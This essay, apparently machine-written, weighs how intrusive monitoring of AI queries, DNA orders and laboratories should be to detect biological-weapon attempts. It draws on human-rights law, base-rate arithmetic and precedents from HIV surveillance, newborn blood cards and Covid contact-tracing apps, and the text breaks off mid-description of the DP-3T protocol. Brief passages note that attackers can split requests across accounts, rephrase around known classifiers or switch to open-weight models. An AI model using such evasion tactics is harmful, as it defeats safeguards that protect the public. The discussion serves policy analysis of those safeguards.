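# Least intrusive monitoring for detecting AI-enabled biological misuse

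## What is monitored, and what makes a regime least intrusive

Biological misuse is the use of biological knowledge, tools or materials to cause harm, most gravely by making and releasing a weapon. People tried this long before AI. In the 1990s the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo made several attempts with botulinum and anthrax, which failed even though the group had millions of dollars to spend. Attempts now need less expertise. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from a Washington think tank, compares the roughly 4,500 people in the American weapons program of the Second World War with Aum's technical staff of fewer than two dozen. It also describes how two Canadian scientists rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, in 2017 for about $100,000, starting from DNA ordered by mail. By April 2025 an OpenAI model, o3, outscored 94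 percent of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and current models are far stronger.

How close AI brings anyone to a biological weapon is a matter of judgment. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of the problem, said in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", as Axios reported in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Her team still recommends nine measures, partly to detect signs of misuse early. Detecting those signs means monitoring people, nearly all of whom are doing nothing wrong. The least intrusive monitoring regime is the one that achieves a given level of protection with the smallest loss of privacy and freedom.

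### From an idea to a weapon

Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, divides the route to biological misuse into two phases. In the planning phase, a person chooses an aim, gathers information and works out a protocol, and may design changes to an organism or toxin. In the physical phase, the person acquires materials, handles and produces the agent, and releases it. The order is approximate because real projects return to earlier steps. Much of this activity is hidden, but other people can observe some of it when the person needs something from them. The three main occasions are asking a company-hosted AI model a question, ordering synthetic DNA, and working in a laboratory.

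Model queries come first, often before anything physical exists. A conversation is also where people are most likely to state their purpose, though few do. Without such a statement, it is hard to infer intent from the question because, as Batalis points out, the underlying science is the same whatever its use. A student, a vaccine designer and an attacker might all ask how a virus gets into a cell. (Research whose results can serve both good and harmful ends is called dual-use research.) Monitoring queries also exposes many innocent people, because users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and a system has to search through all of that to find dangerous biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a catalog of safeguards from an association of AI developers, notes a further weakness: a careful attacker can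 split a request into harmless-looking pieces or spread it over several accounts. An attacker can also use an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, so anyone can run it without the developer seeing the queries.

A company that makes DNA to order sees only the sequence, the customer's name, a delivery address and usually an employer. A sequence that contributes to the harmfulness of a pathogen or toxin is called a sequence of concern. Paying for physical material is better evidence of a serious project than asking a question, but it is still weak evidence of a harmful one because vaccine research uses the same genes. Innocent customers mainly risk losing the secrecy of their research plans. Screening can also miss dangerous sequences. According to CSIS, the main American list of controlled agents and toxins has only 63 entries, or about 150 items when export controls are included,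 and an AI-designed sequence may match none of them.

Laboratory work is the closest of the three to actual harm, and an unexplained experiment with a dangerous organism is hard to dismiss as curiosity. But monitoring of laboratories is patchy. Batalis finds that American research oversight depends mostly on federal funding, which leaves privately funded work largely unmonitored, and that people can equip a working laboratory without using the usual suppliers. Existing oversight covers few people but intrudes deeply on their lives, most clearly through background vetting. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that vetting may fail to predict malicious intent and that it raises privacy concerns for staff.

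### Blocking, logging, review and referral

"Monitoring" covers several acts that intrude to different degrees. Blocking intrudes least on privacy. A classifier, an automated system that sorts messages or orders into permitted and suspect, stops a reply or holds an order without anyone having to read anything or keep a record. Blocking does restrict freedom, because a scientist with a good reason to ask gets no answer.

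Logging stores the material, so even if nobody ever reads it, a thief can steal it, a court can demand it, and the company can use it for something else. The last risk is called mission creep, the use of a monitoring system or its data for purposes other than the one that justified it.

Human review means that a stranger reads what the user wrote, but some of this can be avoided. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which concerns psychological harm in AI conversations, proposes running detectors on the model's replies rather than the user's messages. It also proposes testing those detectors on synthetic conversations, so that staff need not routinely read real ones. Both ideas partly apply to biology, since providers most need to prevent dangerous answers. They work less well against someone who asks only innocuous questions in a suspicious pattern. The paper also warns against treating a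 detection as evidence about a particular user.

Referral, a company's report of a user or customer to the authorities, is the most intrusive step. It can start a criminal investigation, and the company cannot take it back. How much information the company discloses matters as much as whether it reports at all. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), a study of the referral policies of major American AI companies, scores how a company detects and reviews separately from how far it limits the information it discloses. Evaluators who read the same documents from Meta, Microsoft and xAI disagreed about what limits on disclosure the companies had committed to.

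These four acts cannot be ranked simply by intrusiveness, so a company should not always just choose the lowest-ranked one it can. The Frontier Model Forum observes that outright refusals may push malicious users to vary their methods and become harder to detect, so a company can monitor quietly instead of blocking. This gives honest users more freedom but less privacy.

### The five-part test

Five conditions decide whether a monitoring regime is justified:

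1. Legitimate aim: the monitoring serves a stated purpose weighty enough to limit a right, such as protecting life.
2. Effectiveness: it will probably stop, catch or deter real attempts.
3. Necessity: no less intrusive means would do as well.
4. Proportionality: the expected benefit outweighs the harm to the people it affects.
5. Safeguards: rules fix who sees the data, for what purpose and for how long, and someone whom the system wrongly flags can object and obtain a remedy.

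The legal source is a meeting of 31 international law experts in Siracusa, Italy, in spring 1984, described in the AAICJ's *Siracusa Principles*. They met to settle when a state may limit the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main UN human rights treaties. The text appeared as the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985). Under principle 10, a necessary limitation must answer a pressing need, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to it. Under principle 11, the state may use no more restrictive means than the purpose requires, and principle 12 puts the burden of justification on the state. Principle 6, an early rule against mission creep, bars applying a limitation for any purpose other than the one the law prescribed. Principles 8 and 18 require a way to challenge abuse.

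A state may invoke national security only to protect the nation's existence, territory or political independence against force, not against merely local threats. An engineered pandemic could plausibly qualify. A plot to poison one household with a toxin would have to come under public safety, which covers danger to people's lives or physical safety. Neither ground justifies vague or arbitrary limits.

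The Siracusa experts' text interprets a treaty and is not itself binding, but the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights' *The right to privacy in the digital age* draws on it to explain when interference with privacy is arbitrary. The word "intrusive" has a similar source in the UN's *General Comment No. 27*, on freedom of movement, which requires a restriction to be the "least intrusive instrument amongst those which might achieve the desired result".

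*Public Health Ethics* (Childress, Faden and colleagues, 2002) provides the ethical basis. It sets out five "justificatory conditions" for a public health program to override values such as liberty and privacy: effectiveness, proportionality, necessity, least infringement and public justification. It illustrates necessity with tuberculosis. If paying patients to finish their treatment works as well as detaining them, the health authority should pay them. The condition of least infringement distinguishes between kinds of loss that correspond well to the acts of monitoring. Officials should look for the least restrictive alternative when a policy limits autonomy, as blocking does, and the least intrusive one when it invades privacy, as logging and review do. When a policy breaks a confidence, as referral does, they should disclose only what is needed, and only to those who need it.

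The five-part test merges two of these conditions, necessity and least infringement. *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* (Allen and Selgelid, 2017) argues that the two are logically equivalent, since a policy is unnecessary in the relevant sense exactly when something less harmful would achieve the same end. Public justification, the duty to explain an infringement to the people it affects, belongs with the safeguards.

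Companies do most of the monitoring at issue here, but the Covenant binds states. Childress and colleagues allow private groups more latitude than governments because private groups do not have to justify themselves to the whole political public, but still hold them to privacy, confidentiality and openness about conflicts of interest. Susser goes further in *Pandemic surveillance*. A review board decides whether the benefits of a risky study outweigh its dangers to the subjects, and Susser would put surveillance decisions in similarly independent hands, preferably under democratic oversight. An AI company that designs its own monitoring and decides whether the intrusion is worth it is judging its own work, which review boards exist to prevent.

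### Least intrusive at what level of protection?

"Least intrusive" is meaningful only once someone sets how much protection a regime must provide, because otherwise the least intrusive option is no monitoring at all. Allen and Selgelid illustrate this with invented figures, in which an education campaign yields 10 units of benefit for 1 unit of burden and a quarantine yields 20 for 10. The campaign has a much better ratio, but the necessity condition does not favor it, because the condition ranks only equally effective measures and the quarantine yields twice the benefit.

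The same holds for AI. Suppose that automatic blocking alone would stop seven attempts in ten, and that blocking with stored logs and human readers would stop nine. The first design is less intrusive but also less effective, so the necessity test does not settle which to use. Whether stopping two more attempts justifies the logs and the readers is a question of proportionality. If a third design stopped nine without the logs, the logs would fail the necessity test. Kass, who co-wrote the 2002 paper, had earlier proposed a looser rule, under which the less intrusive option is preferred as long as it does not significantly reduce the benefit. That rule is easier to follow in practice, but much depends on what counts as a significant reduction when a single missed attempt could be a disaster.

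The operator of a monitoring system should have the first duty to produce evidence on whether a less intrusive design would work equally well. Childress and colleagues put the burden on those who want the harsher measure, though they accept a good-faith belief backed by reasons and do not always require a trial of the alternatives. Allen and Selgelid object that waiting also harms people, and that anyone who says a milder measure would work equally well should supply some evidence. Their objection is fair in public health but weaker here, because the operator holds the counts of flags, reviews and confirmed cases, and a critic cannot test an alternative without them.

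Another difficulty is that a strict reading seems to permit only one measure. In an opinion discussed by Strasbourg Observers (2018), Judge Lemmens of the European Court of Human Rights argued that if only the least restrictive option is lawful, authorities lose the choice of means they ought to have. Allen and Selgelid propose applying the condition to each specific goal. A model's filters withhold guidance, DNA screening withholds material, and laboratory oversight catches the misuse of agents that someone already has. Since these goals differ, having one measure does not make the others unnecessary. But keeping every conversation and keeping only the flagged ones serve the same goal, so the less intrusive option should be preferred if it works as well.

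### The argument from catastrophic harm

Proportionality is hard to apply to a harm that is enormous and very unlikely. As a hypothetical example, if an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Monitoring that cut the chance by a tenth would save an average of 100 lives a year, while each innocent user would undergo an automatic scan that most would never notice. If the pandemic were a hundred times deadlier, the expected saving would rise to 10,000 lives a year with no change in the intrusion. On this reasoning, broad monitoring is easy to justify.

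Human rights law leaves some room for the argument. *Legal Constraints*, a chapter on surveillance law, quotes the UN High Commissioner's 2014 report as saying that a state with a legitimate aim and proper safeguards might be allowed "quite intrusive surveillance" if it can show that the surveillance is necessary and proportionate to the specific risk. Human Rights Watch, which holds that mass surveillance is disproportionate by nature, relies on another passage of the report, which says that looking for particular needles in a haystack is not enough to justify a program, because its impact on the haystack must be judged "relative to the harm threatened". By that standard, a greater threatened harm can also justify a greater impact.

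The objection to this arithmetic is that it would justify any measure, which makes it useless as a test. If the stakes are set high enough, any drop in probability, even one too small to measure, outweighs any intrusion. That would justify scanning chatbot conversations, reading all email and putting cameras in private homes, as well as equivalent measures against every other catastrophe that somebody can describe. Childress and colleagues saw this danger. They admit in a note that necessity is probably their most controversial condition and that some of them find the word too strong, but they keep it to avoid a purely utilitarian approach that considers only effectiveness and proportionality. Principle 54 of the Siracusa text requires emergency measures to address an "actual, clear, present, or imminent danger" and does not let them rest on mere apprehension of a potential one. The principle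 governs only emergencies in which a state suspends rights, so it does not forbid ordinary measures such as screening DNA orders, but it does count against treating a pandemic that may never come as a standing emergency.

A monitoring regime that would be absurd for catching shoplifters may be reasonable for catching someone who wants to start an epidemic, because the potential harm is so much greater. But the expected benefit also depends on how much the monitoring lowers the probability of an attack, and somebody has to estimate that. If a determined attacker can switch to an open-weight model, monitoring conversations may reduce the probability only slightly. Susser describes privacy as a social good as well as an individual one, and warns that societies without it grow more conformist and can easily give way to authoritarian power. Anyone who counts a small chance of a pandemic should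 also count the small chance that monitoring leads to this. The severity of the harm is therefore a reason to accept more intrusive monitoring, but its proponents still have to show that it works and that nothing less intrusive would be enough.

### The base-rate problem

The base rate is the share of real cases among everything monitored, and for biological weapons it is tiny. Suppose an AI service has 10 million users, ten of whom are making real attempts. Its detector is very good, catching 90 percent of the real attempts and wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everyone else. It finds nine of the ten, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless people, who are called false positives, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is real.

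Suppose every flagged person then goes through a second check of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first's. It keeps 90 percent of the nine attackers, or about eight, and 0.1 percent of the 10,000 other users, or about ten. The improvement is so large because a flag is 900 times as likely for an attacker as for anyone else (90 percent divided by 0.1 percent), so each independent flag multiplies the odds that a user is an attacker by 900. Those odds start at about 1 to a million, rise to about 1 to 1,100 after one flag, and reach roughly 4 to 5 after two.

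| Checks | Real attempts flagged | Harmless users flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Two, independent | about 8 | about 10 | 45% |
| Two, where the second repeats a fifth of the first's false flags | about 8 | about 2,000 | 0.4% |

How much these errors matter depends on what the operator does with a flag. Ten thousand wrongly blocked replies are a nuisance, including to some serious researchers. Ten thousand wrongful referrals would put ten thousand innocent people under suspicion and make the nine real cases hard to find among them. A detector can therefore be accurate enough for blocking replies but not for referring people.

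Police have already faced this problem. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* describes how fingerprint matching earned its reputation on small groups of suspects, while the European Union's new border database was expected to affect 295 million people in 2025. False matches increase with the size of the database. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* predicts very many false positives and false negatives from algorithms that try to identify individual attackers, partly because there are so few known cases to learn from. There are even fewer cases involving biological weapons, so any claimed detection rate of 90 percent is hard to verify.

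One remedy is to monitor a smaller group. Childress and colleagues prefer selective screening to universal screening wherever selective screening achieves the goal. If the same ten attackers were among 100,000 customers for synthetic DNA, the detector would still find nine and wrongly flag only about 100 people. But some attackers may never place an order, or may do so only late in their plans.

The other remedy is a second check, whose value depends almost entirely on its independence from the first. The Frontier Model Forum wants layers of safeguards that fail independently, but real checks seldom do. Two classifiers trained on similar examples make mistakes on the same technical vocabulary. A human reviewer who knows that the system raised an alarm starts out suspicious and reads the same ambiguous text that the system misclassified. In the last row of the table, the second check wrongly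 flags one in five of the people whom the first wrongly flagged, and that change alone raises the number of false flags from ten to 2,000.

A check that draws on different evidence should do better, which is one reason to combine the three monitoring points. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) lists the screening of metadata and audit logs before DNA synthesis among its priority measures, and Batalis reports proposals for a central system that would follow one customer across many suppliers. Such links reduce privacy because they join records that used to be separate. They also provide less independent evidence than it might seem. A vaccine researcher who asks a model about a dangerous virus, orders one of its genes and grows it in a secure laboratory will look suspicious at all three points, for the same innocent reason. Knowing who she is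 and where she works would clear her. Batalis warns that checking this is slow and expensive, and hardest for people at start-ups and small foreign institutions whose names a supplier does not recognize.

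## How HIV registers and newborn blood samples were put to new uses

Long before anyone monitored chatbots, health departments kept lists of named people, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. The lists are old enough to show how later officials use data that their predecessors collected for another purpose. The longest dispute over such lists in the United States has been about HIV.

AIDS appeared in the early 1980s among gay men, and at first nobody knew how it spread. *HIV Surveillance and Name Reporting* (1997), an American Civil Liberties Union position paper, recalls that men with the diagnosis lost their jobs, homes and health insurance, and that some health care providers turned them away. States nevertheless began recording AIDS cases by name almost at once, with little protest. The patients were already gravely ill and known to hospitals, and most soon died. The antibody test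 of the mid-1980s identified people who were still healthy and might stay so for years, and whether to report them by name was a harder question. Being on a government list could ruin them and, without an effective treatment, brought them no benefit. Advocacy groups and public health authorities both opposed reporting them.

Combination drug therapy weakened that case in 1996. Infected people now had a reason to learn their status early, and because the drugs delayed AIDS, AIDS counts no longer showed where the virus was spreading. In December 1999 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued *Guidelines for National Human Immunodeficiency Virus Case Surveillance*, by Fleming, Ward and colleagues, which gives figures from 25 states that already recorded infections by name. People aged 13 to 24 made up 14 percent of new HIV diagnoses there but only 3 percent of AIDS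 diagnoses. Counting HIV infections as well as AIDS cases raised the known number of people living with the disease from 68,384 to 159,083. Few people disputed that health departments needed better counts, but many questioned whether this required collecting names.

### Names or codes

Maryland's legislature rejected name reporting in 1992 and 1994, and in June 1994 the state began using a code instead. The ACLU's *The Maryland Lesson* (1997) describes how it worked. The doctor who ordered an HIV test wrote down a 12-digit number made up of the last four digits of the patient's Social Security number, the date of birth, and digits for race and sex. If the result was positive, the laboratory sent the number to the state. Officials compared it with their AIDS register, converted to the same code, to identify new infections. If they wanted more detail, they telephoned the doctor, who could find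 the patient in a private log. They learned the name only if the patient had AIDS or symptoms that were already reportable in Maryland.

The code's weak point was the Social Security number, which clinics often did not have. Only 61 percent of codes arrived complete in the first six months, and about 77 percent in late 1996, though training raised the share to 96.6 percent at the state's confidential testing sites. According to *Evaluation of a statewide non-name-based HIV surveillance system*, a complete code was 99.8 percent unique, but a code without the Social Security digits was only 77.7 percent unique. Texas used the same code and did worse, partly because it did not require doctors to keep logs, so officials could not fill the gaps. It went back to names after four years because, as the Texas official Sharon Melville says in Relias Media's *Washington state adopts unique identifiers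 for reporting, tracking of HIV*, "the data were not complete enough; they weren't reliable."

The two states and CDC found in a joint study that reporting was nearly 50 percent incomplete. Maryland later found its reporting to be 88 percent complete. CDC concluded that using names was the most likely way to meet its standards, which required a state to record at least 85 percent of cases, with no more than 5 percent duplicates and no more than 5 percent wrong matches. States that wanted federal surveillance money would have to comply. *Epidemiology of HIV Infection in Large Urban Areas in the United States* reports that every state was using names by April 2008.

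The less intrusive design may have been adequate. A code that misses half the cases is worse than a name, but Maryland's later figure met the standard for completeness. That standard was also a choice, and different uses need different levels of completeness. The director of Maryland's AIDS program told the ACLU that for planning services, it hardly matters whether 200 women are infected or 220. Exact records matter much more to an agency that wants to follow each person from infection to death, as the CDC did. The CDC was also not a neutral judge of the experiment, since it paid states to set up name systems and turned down Maryland's requests to fund its code in 1995, 1996 and 1997.

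But the code gave less privacy than its supporters had hoped. Anyone who knew a neighbor's birthday and the right four digits could have worked out her code and looked for it. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2017) warns in its guidelines on the ethics of public health surveillance that a code good enough to link records accurately can easily lead back to a name, although modern encryption may prevent this.

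CDC did set up safeguards for the names. States remove them before sending records to the federal government. CDC also made anonymous testing a condition of federal prevention money, except where state law forbade it. It offered to develop a double-key system for any state that asked. The state would encrypt the names with one key, and only CDC would hold the second key needed to read them. A legal assurance would bar CDC from releasing its key for any purpose except public health, so a governor who later wanted the list for something else would need a key that CDC could not legally provide.

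### Whether names kept people from testing

Opponents of name reporting predicted that people would avoid the test. The ACLU cited a study in which more than 60 percent of people who had tested anonymously said they would not have been tested if officials had received their names. It also cited South Carolina, where the number of men who have sex with men getting tested fell by 51 percent after the state abolished anonymous testing. But that fall reflects the loss of anonymous testing, an option many states kept when they introduced name reporting.

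CDC's *HIV Testing Among Populations at Risk for HIV Infection* reports a survey conducted in nine states in 1995 and 1996. Interviewers recruited men in gay bars, drug users on the street and heterosexuals at clinics for sexually transmitted diseases, and the analysis covered 2,370 people who were uninfected or untested. Of these, 84 percent expected to get tested within a year if they could do so anonymously. Without anonymous testing, the share was 72 percent if nobody reported the results to the state, 73 percent if results were reported with a code, and 61 percent if they were reported with a name. On these figures, reporting names would deter more than a tenth of the people asked, but using codes instead would avoid that effect.

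People's actual behavior gave less cause for alarm. Of the 556 people who had never been tested for HIV, 19 percent gave worry about name reporting as a reason, but only 2 percent gave it as the main one. Fear of bad news was far more common. Gay and bisexual men were the exception. In states with name reporting, 35 percent of the untested men mentioned the worry, compared with 11 percent elsewhere.

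Other studies also found small effects. CDC and six state health departments compared the number of tests at public sites in the year before and the year after reporting began. Fleming and colleagues report that testing rose in four states and fell in two, and that neither fall was statistically significant. Tests among drug users in Michigan, however, fell by about a third. *Does HIV reporting by name deter testing?* (2000) uses interviews with 2,404 people to compare four states that reported names with four that did not. Of those never tested, 17 percent in name-reporting states and 14 percent in the other states cited reporting as a reason, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among drug users who had taken a test, though, 26 percent in name-reporting states had delayed it because of reporting, twice the share in the other states.

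The promised benefits were also hard to find. UCSF's *New Study Finds No Clear Evidence of Benefits in Ongoing Debate* (1999) describes interviews with nearly 2,000 people in eight states who had recently developed AIDS. Follow-up by a health department did not get people into care any sooner, and people notified an average of four partners whether they had tested by name or anonymously. Dennis Osmond, who led the study, thought both sides had exaggerated. The ACLU had earlier cited more worrying figures from related research in its comments on CDC's draft guidelines. When they tested positive, people in name-reporting states had an average of 225 CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, compared with 304 in states without name reporting, which suggests that they were tested later. But the states differed in many other ways, so name reporting may not have been the cause.

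A more basic problem with the reassuring results is that few people knew the rules. Only 19 percent of respondents in the name-reporting states of CDC's survey could state their own state's policy. In New York years later, Tesoriero, Battles and colleagues (2008) found in *The Effect of Name-Based Reporting and Partner Notification on HIV Testing* that only 26.4 percent of high-risk respondents knew that the state received names, and that 5.1 percent gave this as a reason for avoiding or delaying a test. Because a rule cannot deter people who have never heard of it, the studies show only that name reporting did little harm while most people were unaware of it, not how people would react if a health department explained the policy openly, as the condition of public justification requires.

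### From counting cases to finding people

In 1999 the CDC said the register's main federal purpose was to gather statistics, and it let states decide whether to contact the people listed. Contact has since become routine. All states now have a funding mandate to run "Data-to-Care" programs, according to *Practical and Ethical Concerns in Implementing Enhanced Surveillance Methods*. These programs use laboratory results, insurance claims and health records to find people with HIV who have stopped treatment, so that health workers can bring them back into care.

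*Using HIV Surveillance Registry Data to Re-Link Persons to Care* (Buchacz, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes a San Francisco project in which missing data triggered a search. It looked for adults who had no laboratory result from the past nine months and whose last known test showed active virus. Staff then used the register and other medical databases to find and interview them. Such a list will include people who have moved away or whose results went missing. *Advancing data to care strategies for persons with HIV* explains that a Connecticut project dealt with this by comparing the state's list with the clinics' own records before sending anyone out. This second check drew on different evidence and spared some patients a needless visit.

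Using the register to find people who have dropped out of treatment is mission creep by the definition used here, since the register was set up to count cases. It is also plausibly good for the people in it, because a call may save the life of someone who never agreed to let the state look for her. The objection to mission creep is therefore strongest where the new use works against the people whose data is used, which is what people with HIV feared from the next use.

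### Linking people by their viruses

A doctor who starts a patient on HIV treatment usually orders a genetic test of the virus to see which drugs it resists. *Advancing Dialogue About Consent and Molecular HIV Surveillance in the United States* (Molldrem, Smith and McClelland, 2023) describes how health departments reuse the result. The genetic sequence goes to the state's HIV register, where analysts compare it with everyone else's. HIV mutates quickly, so people with nearly identical viruses probably belong to the same recent chain of infection. Health workers can then offer testing, treatment and prevention to people in and around that group. The comparison does not reveal who infected whom, because either of two people may have infected the other, or both may have caught the virus from somebody who has never been tested.

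Since 2018, CDC has required the health departments it funds to submit sequences. KFF Health News' *Critics Worry Government Surveillance of HIV May Hurt More Than It Helps* reports CDC's claim that the method has helped detect about 300 outbreaks, most of them previously unknown. It helped Massachusetts officials see the full size of a 2016 outbreak among people who inject drugs, but in Louisiana it found very few clusters, partly because sequencing took too long. Louisiana officials also already knew who was most at risk. A national requirement is hard to defend as necessary for a state that learns almost nothing from it.

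Patients object that they gave blood so a doctor could choose a drug, and nobody asked whether the state could use it to map their relationships. Many also fear prosecution. Robert Suttle, whom KFF Health News interviewed, pleaded guilty in Louisiana after a former partner accused him in 2008 of hiding his HIV status. He received six months in prison and had to register as a sex offender. He described no use of genetic data in his case, but he worries that a cluster could make someone look like the source of other people's infections. In 2021 CDC counted dozens of states with laws that criminalize exposing others to HIV. An article in the magazine POZ also raises the fear that data will reach immigration authorities. Its writer also co-wrote "We Are People, Not Clusters!", an editorial in the *American Journal of Bioethics*.

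CDC says there is no evidence that HIV sequence data have appeared in any criminal proceeding, according to the American Academy of HIV Medicine (AAHIVM, 2022). CDC also tells health departments not to use sequences to infer who infected whom, but that instruction does not bind a prosecutor with a court order. AIDS United's *What is molecular HIV surveillance?* therefore calls for protection against the data's use in criminal, civil and immigration cases.

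Fear that prosecutors will obtain health records may do damage even if no prosecutor ever requests them. *Nondisclosure prosecutions and population health outcomes* reports no significant change in the number of HIV tests among men who have sex with men in Ottawa after publicity about a local prosecution. But interviews with 27 men revealed a belief that the health department openly shared patients' information with the police.

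In October 2022 the Presidential Advisory Council on HIV/AIDS (PACHA), a federal panel that includes people living with HIV, voted unanimously for reform of molecular HIV surveillance. PACHA's *Molecular HIV Surveillance and Cluster Detection and Response Resolution* credits the method with helping some health agencies direct their services, but asks CDC to require plain-language notices and a way for patients to opt out. According to the Center for HIV Law and Policy (CHLP), the council would also let local programs choose anything from full use to a complete moratorium until safeguards are in place. The resolution was not binding, and CHLP's *Molecular HIV Surveillance* reports that at a council meeting in March 2023 it became clear that CDC would not follow these recommendations. Patients had no right to opt out that October, when CHLP (2023) announced that 110 networks and organizations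 were still asking CDC to meet with people living with HIV before it wrote its next policy.

### Newborn blood in Texas and New Jersey

The police have sought newborn blood samples, as critics feared they would do with HIV records. Soon after a birth, American hospitals prick the baby's heel and blot a few drops of blood onto a card, which a state laboratory tests for rare disorders that need early treatment. The leftover blood contains the child's DNA and lasts for decades.

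Texas used to throw the cards away, but in 2002 it began to keep them indefinitely without asking parents. A group of parents sued in 2009, arguing that this was an unlawful search and seizure. That year the legislature gave parents a right to object, and in December the state settled by agreeing to destroy more than five million cards. Two months later the *Texas Tribune*, a news site, revealed that the state had supplied about 800 samples, without names, to an armed forces laboratory that was building a DNA database to help identify missing people and solve old crimes. A 2011 law required the state to get a parent's consent before keeping a card for research.

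New Jersey kept its newborn blood cards for 23 years. In 2021 its state police suspected a man of a sexual assault committed in 1996 but did not have enough evidence for a warrant to take his DNA. According to a lawsuit that the state's public defender and the *New Jersey Monitor* filed in 2022, the police subpoenaed the newborn screening laboratory and obtained the blood of the man's child, then about nine years old. They used the analysis of that blood to get a warrant for the father's DNA. Other parents brought a federal class action in 2023. In 2024, while that case was pending, the state cut the storage period to two years for most cards and restricted police access.

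The shorter storage period is probably the more reliable of New Jersey's two reforms, because a later attorney general can relax the limit on police access and a court can override it. Under a two-year rule, the state would have destroyed the child's blood card about seven years before the police asked for it.

### What WHO asks of surveillance

WHO's guidelines start from a duty to conduct surveillance. Guideline 1 obliges countries to build workable systems with a clear purpose and a plan for using the data, because officials cannot treat or prevent problems they do not know about. The guidelines cite the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 as an example of how much damage a lack of monitoring can do. Guideline 12 gives individuals a matching duty to contribute, based on reciprocity, because everyone is likely to benefit from the system. A health authority does not have to ask for consent if it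 needs complete data and has proper protections in place.

The guidelines allow data to be collected without consent but restrict what is done with it. Those responsible must look for possible harms beforehand and keep checking for them, and the benefits must be proportional to the risks. Recording names may be justified at the local level, while higher levels receive only anonymous or combined figures. Guideline 17 bars sharing identifiable data with agencies likely to act against the people it identifies, or for purposes unrelated to public health. Police, security services and benefits offices should usually get access only for a compelling reason and after legal due process.

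WHO's *Ethics in public health surveillance* (2024) puts the rule more strongly, stating that such data should "never" be used to take action against individuals, but it repeats the exception for due process. Because of that exception, the protection Guideline 17 gives depends on how local law defines due process. A New Jersey official could have cited the subpoena as legal process, although police can generally obtain one without first showing a judge probable cause.

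### How far the comparison with misuse detection holds

Without its exception, Guideline 17 would make much of misuse detection pointless, because stopping someone who is really trying to build a biological weapon may require an AI company or DNA supplier to call the police. When an AI company is justified in doing so is a separate question. The guideline exists to protect patients, and the people misuse detection is meant to find differ from patients in ways that affect almost every part of the argument.

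Patients seldom try to evade HIV surveillance. Some avoid a test or give a false name, but publishing how the surveillance works does not change the viral genes it analyzes. In contrast, an attacker who learns exactly what an AI company's classifier looks for can rephrase a question to avoid detection. The company therefore has a reason for secrecy that CDC never had. That reason applies only to how its detectors work, because telling users what data it stores, for how long and who may read it helps an attacker much less.

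HIV infections are also common enough that most flags would be correct. In CDC's nine-state survey, 200 of the 2,570 people interviewed said they had HIV. The detector from the earlier example, with its 90 percent detection rate and 0.1 percent error rate, would find 180 of them and flag two or three others by mistake. About 99 percent of its flags would be right, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when it was used to look for attackers. Mistakes are also much less harmful. A patient whom Data-to-Care wrongly lists as out of treatment gets an unnecessary phone call, while a researcher whom a company wrongly reports may face a criminal investigation.

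The argument from reciprocity is also weaker for AI monitoring. A person on the HIV register may get treatment as a result. An AI user gets a slightly lower chance of dying in an engineered pandemic, a real benefit but one shared with everybody, including people who are never monitored. If the system flags her by mistake, the flag harms her and brings her no benefit. WHO's case for dispensing with consent therefore does not fully apply, and a company that relies on it needs stronger protections for the people it wrongly flags.

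The clearest lesson that applies to both patients and suspects is that stored data can be put to new uses. The Texas and New Jersey cards could be reused because they had been kept, and police later sought Covid contact-tracing data as well. An AI company that keeps all conversations for years is in the same position as the New Jersey laboratory, whatever it promises about how it will use them. Quickly deleting unflagged material removes most of this risk and weakens protection only slightly, unless investigators can show that they often need old conversations to recognize an attempt.

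CDC's double key is worth copying for the flagged material that a company has to keep. A promise not to reuse data is weak if the organization that made it can change its mind alone. If an outside body held the second key and could release it only for a suspected attempt at biological misuse, neither the company's marketing department nor a future management could quietly open the archive. A court might still compel both parties to give access, so the arrangement protects better against mission creep than against police demands.

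CDC set the accuracy that Maryland's code had to meet, judged the code against it and paid for the alternative. An AI company has even more control over such a decision because it alone holds the data needed for the comparison. It should publish its target detection level before it rejects a similar design, so that outsiders can tell whether the design failed or the target ruled it out from the start.

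The studies of deterrence found small effects, but most of the people studied did not know the policy, and they needed a medical test that they could not easily get elsewhere. The studies are therefore weak evidence that monitoring AI use would deter few scientists. A biologist who learns that her questions might reach the police can switch to an open-weight model the same day, and so can an attacker. Any counterpart to Guideline 17 here should let scientists know in advance that their names will not go to the police on the basis of an automatic flag alone, and that a person who understands the biology will review the case first.

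## Covid contact-tracing apps and the data they collected

New Jersey's police could use a child's blood card because the state had kept it. In spring 2020, a group of European computer scientists set out to design an app that would warn people they had been near someone with Covid without giving the state a comparable record to keep. Other teams built apps that gave health authorities more data. Millions of people soon had one kind or the other on their phones, so there is evidence on whether the less intrusive design worked and on what police and governments did with the data the other apps collected.

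Contact tracing means finding the people an infected person may have infected, which health workers usually do through interviews. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer et al., 2020) gives two reasons why interviews could not keep up with Covid. About half of transmission happened before the infected person had symptoms, so contacts had to be warned quickly, and people cannot name the strangers who sat near them on a train. A phone can record those encounters and warn the strangers within hours.

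### How phones record a meeting

The scientists called their design DP-3T. In its simplest version it works like this:

1. Each phone picks a secret random number, the seed, and replaces it every day by putting it through a hash function H, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The seed for day t is S(t) = H(S(t − 1)).
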